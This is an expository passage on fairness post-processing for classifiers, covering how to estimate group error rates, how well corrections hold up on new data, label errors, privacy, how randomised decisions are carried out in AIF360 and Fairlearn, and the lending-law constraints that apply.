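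The bootstrap draws many new datasets from the original, with replacement, and computes the smoothed estimate on each. The average of these estimates is the final estimate, and their spread gives a confidence interval. The bootstrap assumes that redrawing from the sample resembles drawing from the population, which is doubtful for tiny groups. If a group has a single positive, about 37% of the redrawn datasets omit it, and α and β largely determine the estimates from those datasets. If the group has no positives, it has none in any redrawn dataset either, and the interval for its rate is far too narrow.

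The Bayesian method gives each group's rate a Beta(α, β) prior. After k positives are observed among N people, the posterior is Beta(α + k, β + N − k). The user draws rates from these posteriors, computes their ratio for each draw, and reports the average and range of the ratios. This assumes independent cases and a reasonable prior, and the prior matters most for the groups with the least data.

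Morina and colleagues tested the three methods on synthetic data with six groups. The sparse group made up 5% of the population and had a base rate of 0.05, while the largest had a base rate of 0.95, so the true ratio of their base rates was 19. In a sample of 300 people, the sparse group has no positives nearly half the time. All three estimates approached the true value as the samples grew. The Bayesian estimate had the lowest mean squared error at every size, and in small samples the bootstrap did slightly worse than plain smoothing.

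The test may overstate the advantage of the Bayesian method, which used α = β = 1/3 while the other two used 0.01. Since the smoothing formula is also the mean of the Bayesian distribution, some of that advantage may come from the larger constants. The test measured only how well each method estimates a ratio, not whether using its rates in the linear program leads to fairer decisions.

On the census data with 20 groups, the smoothed estimates put every post-processed model within the chosen limit, but the bootstrap and Bayesian intervals contained the limit, so the true ratios could have been above it. A lender whose intervals contain the limit can solve the program once for each simulated or redrawn set of rates. If the mixing probabilities for a small group vary widely between runs, the data do not support a separate rule for that group.

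### When the correction made disparities worse

To see what happens on new data, Putzel and Lee imposed equalized odds for several labels on four datasets. They first fitted and tested on the same people, then fitted on 80% and tested on the other 20%, five times. They measured disparity as the average difference between the groups' rates over all combinations of final label and true outcome.

| Dataset | Records | Labels | Accuracy: before, same data, new data | Disparity: before, same data, new data |
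|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 22,406 | 3 | 88%, 88%, 83% | 0.11, 0, 0.01 |
| Parkinson's severity | 5,875 | 3 | 93%, 91%, 82% | 0.04, 0, 0.05 |
| Cannabis use | 1,885 | 3 | 74%, 71%, 61% | 0.07, 0, 0.16 |
| Weight categories | 1,490 | 5 | 78%, 73%, 41% | 0.05, 0, 0.07 |

The method reduced disparity to zero on the fitting data in all four datasets. On new data, only the largest dataset kept most of the improvement. In the other three, disparity rose above its original level, and for cannabis use it more than doubled. Besides being smaller, these three datasets started with small disparities, which leave little room for improvement and are easy to overshoot.

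Putzel and Lee attribute the failures to small samples and many labels, but these cannot fully explain the result on the weight data. Each fitting set had roughly 120 people per gender and category. Random error from samples of that size should lower accuracy by several points, but it fell by 32. The fitting and test parts probably also differed systematically. Noise in the test also inflates the last column, because even a perfectly fair rule shows some difference between groups in a finite sample.

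### What the guarantees say

The linear program does not amplify errors in the estimated rates. If the estimate of a group's TPR is off by d, its new TPR is off by (p1 − p0) × d, which is never larger than d in magnitude. The true gap therefore exceeds the sample gap by at most the sum of the two groups' errors, whichever rule the solver returns.

Mishler and colleagues study programs that limit the gaps in both error rates. They prove that the fitted rule's excess loss over the best fair rule and the amount by which its true gaps exceed the tolerances both shrink at least as fast as the errors in the estimated coefficients. When the true outcomes are recorded, those errors fall in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves them. The sample must come from the population the rule will apply to and include positives and negatives from each group.

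The result gives a rate of improvement but not a required sample size. It also doesn't cover the mixing probabilities. If two different rules are almost equally good, which one is chosen may depend on the sample.

Checking a fitted rule takes a lot of data too. Mishler and colleagues fitted their COMPAS rule on half of the 5,278 defendants and tested it on the other half. With a tolerance of 0.05, the estimated gaps in the test half were 0.05 and 0.03, but the 95% intervals extended to 0.12 and 0.10. These results are consistent with the rule meeting the tolerance but don't establish that it does.

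Xian and Zhao's LinearPost is also subject to prediction error. Under equal opportunity and equalized odds, it needs each person's probability of belonging to every combination of group and outcome, and a model has to predict these probabilities even when the group is known. The correction itself can then be fitted on people without recorded outcomes. Adding more of them reduces the sampling error but not the prediction error.

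Their bounds cover the prediction errors. If the estimated risks are off by a total of e per person on average, the loss exceeds the lowest possible fair loss by at most e. As noted earlier, errors in the group probabilities can push the gap above the tolerance α by no more than their relative size, g. The extra loss they cause is at most

2g / (α + g)

when no decision costs more than 1. The bounds apply to LinearPost if almost everyone has a single best label after the correction, which its tiny random numbers ensure. This last bound is weak. With g = 0.02 and α = 0.05 it allows an extra loss of 0.57, and with α = 0 it allows 2, more than the loss can ever be.

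### Wrong group labels

More data reduces random error but does not correct wrong records. Awasthi and colleagues study a lender who fits the coefficients on data with some wrong group labels but knows each new applicant's true group.

Random errors in the group labels make the classifier look fairer than it is, so the program corrects too little. Suppose that 20% of each group in the loan example is recorded, at random, as belonging to the other group. Each recorded group is then a mixture of the two, and the true positive rates appear to be 0.785 and 0.686, a gap about half the real one. Under equalized odds, the program returns p1A ≈ 0.892 and p0B ≈ 0.046. When the lender applies these to the true groups, the gap in true positive rates falls from 0.2 to 0.095 and the gap in false positive rates from 0.1 to 0.037. The rule makes 220 expected errors, compared with 243.75 for the full correction.

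Awasthi and colleagues prove that equalized-odds post-processing never widens either gap under two conditions:

- Among people with the same outcome and true group, the original prediction is independent of the recorded group.
- For repayers and defaulters separately, the share of A with a wrong label plus the share of B with a wrong label is at most one, and neither share is itself one.

If the mislabelled shares of the two groups add up to less than one, which is a mild condition, any existing gap shrinks. At 50% mislabelling in each group, the recorded groups in the example look identical, so the program changes nothing.

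The first condition is easier to violate. Labels might be wrong mostly for people with incomplete files, whom the classifier also tends to misjudge. When Awasthi and colleagues altered labels in census data only for people the classifier had misclassified, even moderate mislabelling raised the gaps far above their original level.

Another experiment tested a realistic source of wrong gender labels, using survey data on drug use. A model predicted each person's gender from two personality scores and was wrong 40% of the time. For amphetamines, fitting on the predicted genders reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.085 to 0.076 and the gap in false positive rates from 0.106 to 0.065. For cannabis, the gap in false positive rates grew from 0.052 to 0.073. It also grew with the correct genders, so sampling error is the likely cause. Each fitting set had only about 100 non-users of each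 gender, which gives the gap a standard error of roughly 0.07.

The theorem does not apply if the labels are also wrong when the lender makes new decisions. In the loan example, with 20% mislabelling at both stages, the gaps fall only to 0.131 and 0.059.

### Outcomes that the decision hides or changes

A bank normally observes repayment only for the loans it made. To calculate group B's TPR, it also needs to know how many of the 310 refused applicants would have repaid, which here is 40. It could estimate this number by approving a random tenth of them. Those 31 loans would include about four repayers, which scales up to 40, but with a standard error of about 18. That alone gives B's TPR a standard error of about 0.11, more than twice the sampling error calculated above.

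In other settings, the decision changes the outcome itself. Mishler and colleagues give the example of a school district that assigns tutors to students who are likely to fail. Among students who would fail without a tutor, 60% of the minority group and 40% of the majority already have one. A predictor of failure has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds on the recorded outcomes. But students who pass because of tutoring are recorded as successes. If tutoring saves half of the students who need it and get it, the predictor flags only 59% of the minority students who would fail without a tutor, compared with 66% in the majority.

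Their solution keeps the linear program and redefines the outcome as what would have happened without the intervention. A model estimates this from people who did not receive the intervention and applies it to everyone. If m is a person's estimated chance of failing without a tutor, a group's false positive rate becomes

(sum of 1 − m over the flagged students) / (sum of 1 − m over all students)

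and the other coefficients change in the same way. This relies on three assumptions:

- One person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome, and the recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the treatment received.
- Everyone has some chance of going without the intervention.
- Among people with the same recorded facts, the decision is unrelated to what would have happened without it.

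For a bank, making the loan corresponds to "no intervention". A bank that has always followed its classifier violates the second assumption, because nobody the classifier rejected has received a loan. In the child-welfare data, Mishler and colleagues removed about 20% of the calls because those calls were almost certain to be investigated. The third assumption is the hardest to defend. For COMPAS, they had only gender, age, prior crimes and the type of charge, and they treat that analysis as an illustration of the method.

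To reduce the error caused by a poor outcome model, the method adds a second model that estimates each person's chance of receiving the intervention. It uses the recorded outcomes to correct the first model's mistakes, giving more weight to types of people whose outcomes are rarely observed. The remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors. If each model is off by about 0.1, together they contribute an error of about 0.01, which is the size of 1/√n for a sample of n = 10,000 people. In simulations with 100 to 20,000 people, this version approached the best fair rule at the 1/√n rate, while a version using only the outcome model approached it more slowly.

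### When the population changes

All these results assume that new applicants resemble the fitting sample. If they don't, a rule may stop being fair, depending on the criterion and on what has changed. Suppose a recession lowers group A's base rate from 0.5 to 0.4, while the classifier's TPR and FPR stay the same in each group. Equal opportunity, false-positive-rate parity and equalized odds still hold, because they don't depend on base rates. Under the statistical-parity rule, however, A's selection rate falls to 0.44 while B's stays at 0.5, a gap of 0.06. The loss coefficients also change, so even a rule that is still fair may no longer have the lowest loss.

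If the error rates themselves change, the other criteria fail too. An advertising campaign might attract applicants in B with short credit histories and lower B's TPR to 0.5. The equal-opportunity rule keeps A's TPR at 0.6, leaving a gap of 0.1. The lender can monitor selection rates immediately, but it learns about a change in TPR only after borrowers repay or default, and only for the applicants it approved.

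Unfair errors can also change the data. Awasthi and colleagues simulated a service that loses members of a group when it makes too many mistakes about them, which leaves less data on that group for the next round. Equalized-odds post-processing helped prevent this feedback loop, even when many group labels were wrong.

### Estimating the rates privately

The mixing probabilities depend on people's group labels, so publishing them can reveal something about an individual's race or gender. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) limits this risk with differential privacy, which bounds how much one person's data can affect the result. With a privacy parameter of 1, changing one person's group changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. Smaller parameters give stronger protection.

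One approach is to train the base classifier without group labels, add random noise to each cell of the confusion tables, and solve the linear program with slightly looser fairness limits to allow for the noise. In the loan example with a parameter of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 people per cell. This adds an error of about 0.02 to B's TPR, less than half the sampling error. With ten times as many applicants, the added error drops to 0.002, because it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

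The proven limits are far more conservative. For two groups, 1,000 applicants and 95% confidence, they allow 244 extra errors and an extra gap of 0.51 in true positive rates, which is no protection. With 100,000 applicants, they fall to about 2.4 extra errors per 1,000 people and an extra gap of 0.004. These limits cover only the difference between the private rule and the ordinary one on the fitting data, so sampling error is additional.

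In an experiment on about 2,000 US communities, Jagielski and colleagues found that private post-processing gave good trade-offs between accuracy and fairness at meaningful levels of privacy. A private method that enforces fairness during training did not, but it does not need the group label for each new decision. They expect this method to do better on larger datasets.

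## Carrying out the random decisions

After solving the linear program, the lender still has to decide each application. Suppose it uses the equalized-odds rule for yes/no predictions, and an applicant in group B gets an original "no". The lender looks up the chance of a final "yes" for that combination, which is 1/16, or 0.0625. It then draws a random number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and approves the applicant if u is below 0.0625. If u is 0.041, the applicant gets the loan.

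The lender should record the original prediction, the group label, the mixing probabilities in force, u and the final decision. An auditor needs this record to tell a legitimate reversal from a mistake or a favour by staff, and can use it to repeat every comparison and check that about one in sixteen of B's original refusals became approvals.

The rule always refuses people in A with an original "no" and always approves people in B with an original "yes", so 390 of the 1,000 applications need no random draw. Draws decide the other 610. On average, they change 85 of the original decisions, turning about 66 approvals in A into refusals and about 19 refusals in B into approvals.

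### Independent draws or a fixed share

With a separate draw for each person, the number of changed decisions varies by chance. A lender that decides in batches can instead pick exactly 7/32 of A's approved applicants at random and refuse them, and do the same for the approvals in B. Each person's chance is the same either way, but the totals vary less. For the 1,000 applicants, ignoring rounding, the standard deviations are:

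| Quantity | Independent draws | Fixed share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | 8.3 | 0 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.017 | 0.011 |

Rejecting a fixed share of A's approved applicants determines how many lose their loans, but not how many of those would have repaid, so the error rates still vary. Statistical parity depends only on the number of approvals, so a fixed share equalizes the selection rates in every batch, apart from rounding. Even with independent draws, the random decisions matter less than sampling variation in the data. Under equal opportunity, the gap in true positive rates had a standard deviation of about 0.05 from estimating the rates on 1,000 past cases.

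A lender that decides applications one at a time can get nearly the same stability from a running total. It starts the total at a random number between 0 and 1, adds 1/16 for every applicant in B with an original "no", and approves the applicant who brings the total to or past the next whole number. Because the start is random, each of these applicants has a 1/16 chance of approval, and the number of approvals always stays within one of its expected value. But after an approval, the next fifteen such applicants have no chance, so anyone who can see the outcomes could time an application to improve their chances.

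### IBM's implementation

AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) is IBM's open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing bias. Its newest release on PyPI is 0.6.1, which piwheels' *aif360* page dates to April 2024. IBM adapted the toolkit's equalized-odds method, in *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018), from code that Geoff Pleiss wrote in 2017. Orange Data Mining, a data-analysis program, uses the same algorithm.

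Two thirds of the terms in the file's constraints are always zero, because they count impossible cases, such as true positives where the original prediction was "no". The remaining terms form the two equalized-odds rows derived earlier, which require exact equality, with no option to set a tolerance.

The objective is not the expected loss. It is the sum of both groups' false positive rates and false negative rates, with no weights for group size, base rate or cost. In the loan example, the coefficients of p1A, p0A, p1B and p0B are −0.6, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.5. Under equalized odds, both groups share one FPR, F, and one TPR, T, so the objective is

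2 × (F + 1 − T)

and the solver makes T − F as large as possible. The largest value in the example is 0.469, at the corner where F is 0.156 and T is 0.625. Refusing or approving everyone gives 0. The code therefore returns the same rule as the program that minimizes expected errors.

If the classifier's error rates stay the same, the two objectives lead to the same rule as long as positives make up between 20% and about 69% of the population. When only 5% are positive, the code still returns the corner, although refusing everyone would make less than a third as many errors. There are then 19 negatives for every positive, so the unweighted sum gives a false negative 19 times the weight of a false positive. A hospital screening for a rare disease might accept that ratio, but a lender probably would not, and the class has no setting to change it.

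#### Rounding down

To apply the rule, IBM's code shuffles the people in each group who have the same original prediction and reverses the decisions at the front of the list. It calculates how many to reverse by multiplying the size of the list by the probability of a reversal and rounding down. For A's approved applicants, this probability is 7/32, or about 22%:

| A's approved applicants in the batch | Expected refusals | Refusals by the code | Actual share |
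|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0 | 0% |
| 9 | 1.97 | 1 | 11% |
| 50 | 10.94 | 10 | 20% |
| 300 | 65.63 | 65 | 21.7% |

When the code runs on one person, it never changes the prediction unless the probability of a reversal is 1. A lender that ran it separately for each applicant would therefore apply the base classifier unchanged, with its gaps of 0.2 in true positive rates and 0.1 in false positive rates. A test on a large batch would not reveal the problem.

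Adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the expected count before rounding down fixes this. With nine applicants, the repaired code would refuse two of them about 97% of the time and one the rest of the time, for an average of 1.97 refusals. For a single applicant, the repaired version is the same as an independent draw.

If a user sets a seed, which is a starting value that makes a sequence of random numbers repeatable, the code returns to it at the start of every batch. Suppose a lender sets a seed and enters A as the privileged group. If two batches contain the same number of approved applicants from A, the code refuses the people in the same positions on both lists of those applicants. If the lists are in order of arrival, when people apply can determine who loses a loan.

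Anyone whose group label matches neither of the two groups gets a 0, which usually means "no", whatever the classifier predicted. A lender has to separately handle applicants who belong to a third group or have no group label.

### Fairlearn's threshold optimiser

Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer usually starts from scores and searches a grid instead of solving a linear program. According to Fairlearn's reference page, it tries 1,000 values of the constrained rate by default and keeps the best one. Users can maximize accuracy or balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and 1 − FPR). Under equalized odds, balanced accuracy ranks rules in the same order as IBM's unweighted sum. Since version 0.13.0, users can set a tolerance for every criterion except equalized odds.

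In the Fairlearn user guide's demonstration of the method, chance affects only a narrow band of scores. A "yes" predicts that a hospital patient with diabetes will be readmitted. To equalize the true positive rates of women and men, the optimiser gives a "yes" to every woman with a score above 0.110 and to 37% of those between 0.096 and 0.110.

Equalized odds can involve far more chance. If one group's ROC curve lies above the others, the optimiser has to bring that group down to the common point by ignoring the scores of a random share of its members and tossing a weighted coin for them. In the guide's example with racial groups, this share is 44.5% for Asian patients and 7.1% for white patients, and the coin gives a "yes" 51.1% of the time. An Asian patient therefore has a 23% chance of a "yes" with the lowest possible score and a 78% chance with the highest. For white patients, the figures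 are about 4% and 97%.

Much of this randomness is avoidable. With fine-grained scores, choosing randomly between two thresholds that are further apart can achieve the same error rates without randomizing decisions for the highest and lowest scores. Fairlearn's developers warn that giving everyone some chance of a "yes" is unacceptable in some applications.

Fairlearn lets users pass a whole number as a seed to reproduce its random predictions. But if a lender decides one application at a time and passes the same seed each time, every applicant gets the same random number. The applicants from A whom the classifier approved should each have a 25/32 chance of approval, but the lender would approve all of them or refuse all of them.

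### Different answers for the same record

Under the equalized-odds rule, about 66 of A's 300 approved applicants lose their loans, though their records may be no different from those of the 234 who keep theirs. Pleiss and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own method and add that spreading the burden more evenly would not reduce the number of errors.

*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with credit scores, using the same data as Hardt and colleagues. It examines a rule with two thresholds and one fixed probability of a loan for all scores between them. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both had a 50% chance of a loan, although the first was 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25.

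Small and colleagues also object that the groups face different sets of chances. In their example, some white applicants had a 50% chance and some Black applicants a 97.2% chance, and neither group could get the other's chance. Likewise, in the loan example, applicants in A have a chance of 0 or 0.78, while those in B have a chance of 0.0625 or 1, so nobody in A is certain of a loan and nobody in B is certain of a refusal.

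Without the randomness, the rule would still treat some similar people differently, because a fixed threshold approves one applicant and refuses another whose score is a point lower. In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, Zuo and Khalili (2026) study applicants who can use effort or money to improve their features. They prove that, under mild conditions, a fixed threshold always gives some pairs of nearly identical people very different outcomes. Drawing the threshold at random can prevent this. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 600 and 640, each extra point in that range adds 2.5 percentage points to an applicant's chance of approval. Zuo and Khalili divide the possible thresholds into small intervals, limit the probability of each interval, and use another linear program to find the most accurate distribution.

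Small and colleagues likewise replace the single fixed probability with a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 between two thresholds. On the credit data, the applicant with a score of 49.5 was then 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with a score of 25, depending on the curve. Accuracy for white applicants was 82.42% with the fixed probability and between 82.43% and 82.44% with the curves. The remaining gaps in equalized odds stayed below 0.0002.

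This remedy needs scores, so a lender with only yes/no predictions cannot use it. It also conflicts with the aim of limiting random decisions to a narrow band near the cutoff, because a narrow band brings back the jump between neighbouring scores. Widening the band makes the slope gentler but exposes more people to the draw.

### Trying again

Someone who loses a random draw has a reason to apply again. An applicant in B with an original "no" has a 1/16 chance of approval each time, so ten independent attempts give a 48% chance of at least one approval.

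Repeat applications also undo much of the fairness correction. Suppose everyone who is refused applies once more, keeping the same original prediction but getting a new random draw. Applicants in A whom the classifier originally approved then have a 95% chance of getting a loan, and applicants in B whom it originally refused have a 12% chance. The true positive rates become 0.76 in A and 0.65 in B, which restores more than half of the original gap.

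The lender can prevent this by storing u and reusing it whenever the same person applies. It could also calculate u from the applicant's identity number and a key, using a function whose output looks random. The key has to stay secret, or staff and applicants could work out the result in advance. Reusing u is better than reusing the decision because, if the applicant's finances improve and the classifier changes its prediction to "yes", the lender compares the same u with the new, higher probability.

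A fresh draw at each lender may be an advantage. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024) argues for randomizing many allocations of scarce goods because one uncertain judgement can influence the next, so that an early refusal leads to more refusals. If ten lenders relied on the same classifier without randomness, a person it wrongly rejected would be refused ten times. With independent draws, at least one lender might approve that person. The argument is weaker for a rule that refuses some of the people the classifier approved, since their loans don't go to anyone else.

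### Giving a reason

Refused applicants usually want to know why. For the 66 people in A, the reason is that a random draw reversed the classifier's approval. About 52 of them would have repaid. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give refused applicants specific principal reasons, at least on request, but applicants can't learn what to improve from the result of a random draw.

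The lender can at least disclose the probabilities. Fairlearn's *Mitigation* page notes that identical data can produce different outputs, and that users can inspect the probabilities behind them. A published table of mixing probabilities and a stored u would let an applicant verify that the lender followed its own rule, though the applicant might still not accept the rule.

A rule without random draws would still involve some chance, because training the same kind of model on a different random sample changes the predictions for some people, usually those near the cutoff. This chance is harder to see than a random draw, and the lender cannot state its odds as exactly.

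### Decisions without randomness

Morina and colleagues note that legal or other requirements may rule out random decisions, and suggest separate fixed thresholds for each group in that case. On their census data, this variant had the highest loss. Compared with randomizing the yes/no predictions, it raised the true positive rate from 0.54 to 0.60, but also raised the false positive rate from 0.043 to 0.076.

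With coarse scores, fixed thresholds usually need a tolerance too. In the loan example with the four-valued score, the best fixed rule for equal opportunity with a tolerance of 0.05 approves applicants in A who score at least 3 and applicants in B who score at least 2. Its true positive rates are 0.8 in A and 0.85 in B. It makes 240 errors, compared with 212.5 for the randomized rule at the same tolerance. The fixed rule also makes 100 more loans in B, 75 of them to people who would default, while the randomized rule refuses half of A's applicants who score 3.

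A larger tolerance can make randomness unnecessary at no extra loss, but only if the best rule at that tolerance uses fixed thresholds.

### Using group labels in each decision

The rule still needs each person's group label, even if the draw is stored or the thresholds are fixed. Fairlearn's optimiser and IBM's code both require the label for every prediction. Applicants who report their own group may have a reason to misreport it. Under the equalized-odds rule, applicants in B have better chances than applicants in A with the same original prediction, so everyone in A would gain by claiming to belong to B.

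Fairlearn's developers warn that separate thresholds for each group might count as disparate treatment under US law or direct discrimination under EU law, which both mean treating people worse because of a protected trait. Group-specific mixing probabilities raise the same issue. In US employment, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination on these and other grounds, and Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race or sex, with exceptions such as monitoring mortgage lending. The federal retreat from disparate-impact rules also weakens the argument that a firm needs a group-specific correction to avoid liability for unequal outcomes.

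EU equality law allows some positive action to compensate for disadvantages, but statistical differences between groups do not by themselves justify different treatment. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers use statistics to set different premiums for men and women. A lender would therefore have to defend its mixing probabilities as positive action. Applicants in A who lose loans could object that the equalized-odds rule withdraws about 66 loans from their group but adds only about 19 in B.

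The EU's AI Act deals with a narrower question, whether a firm may process the sensitive data. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring, process data such as ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The conditions in Article 10(5) suit estimating the mixing probabilities once better than applying a rule that needs every new applicant's group label. Permission to process the data does not make it lawful to treat the groups differently.
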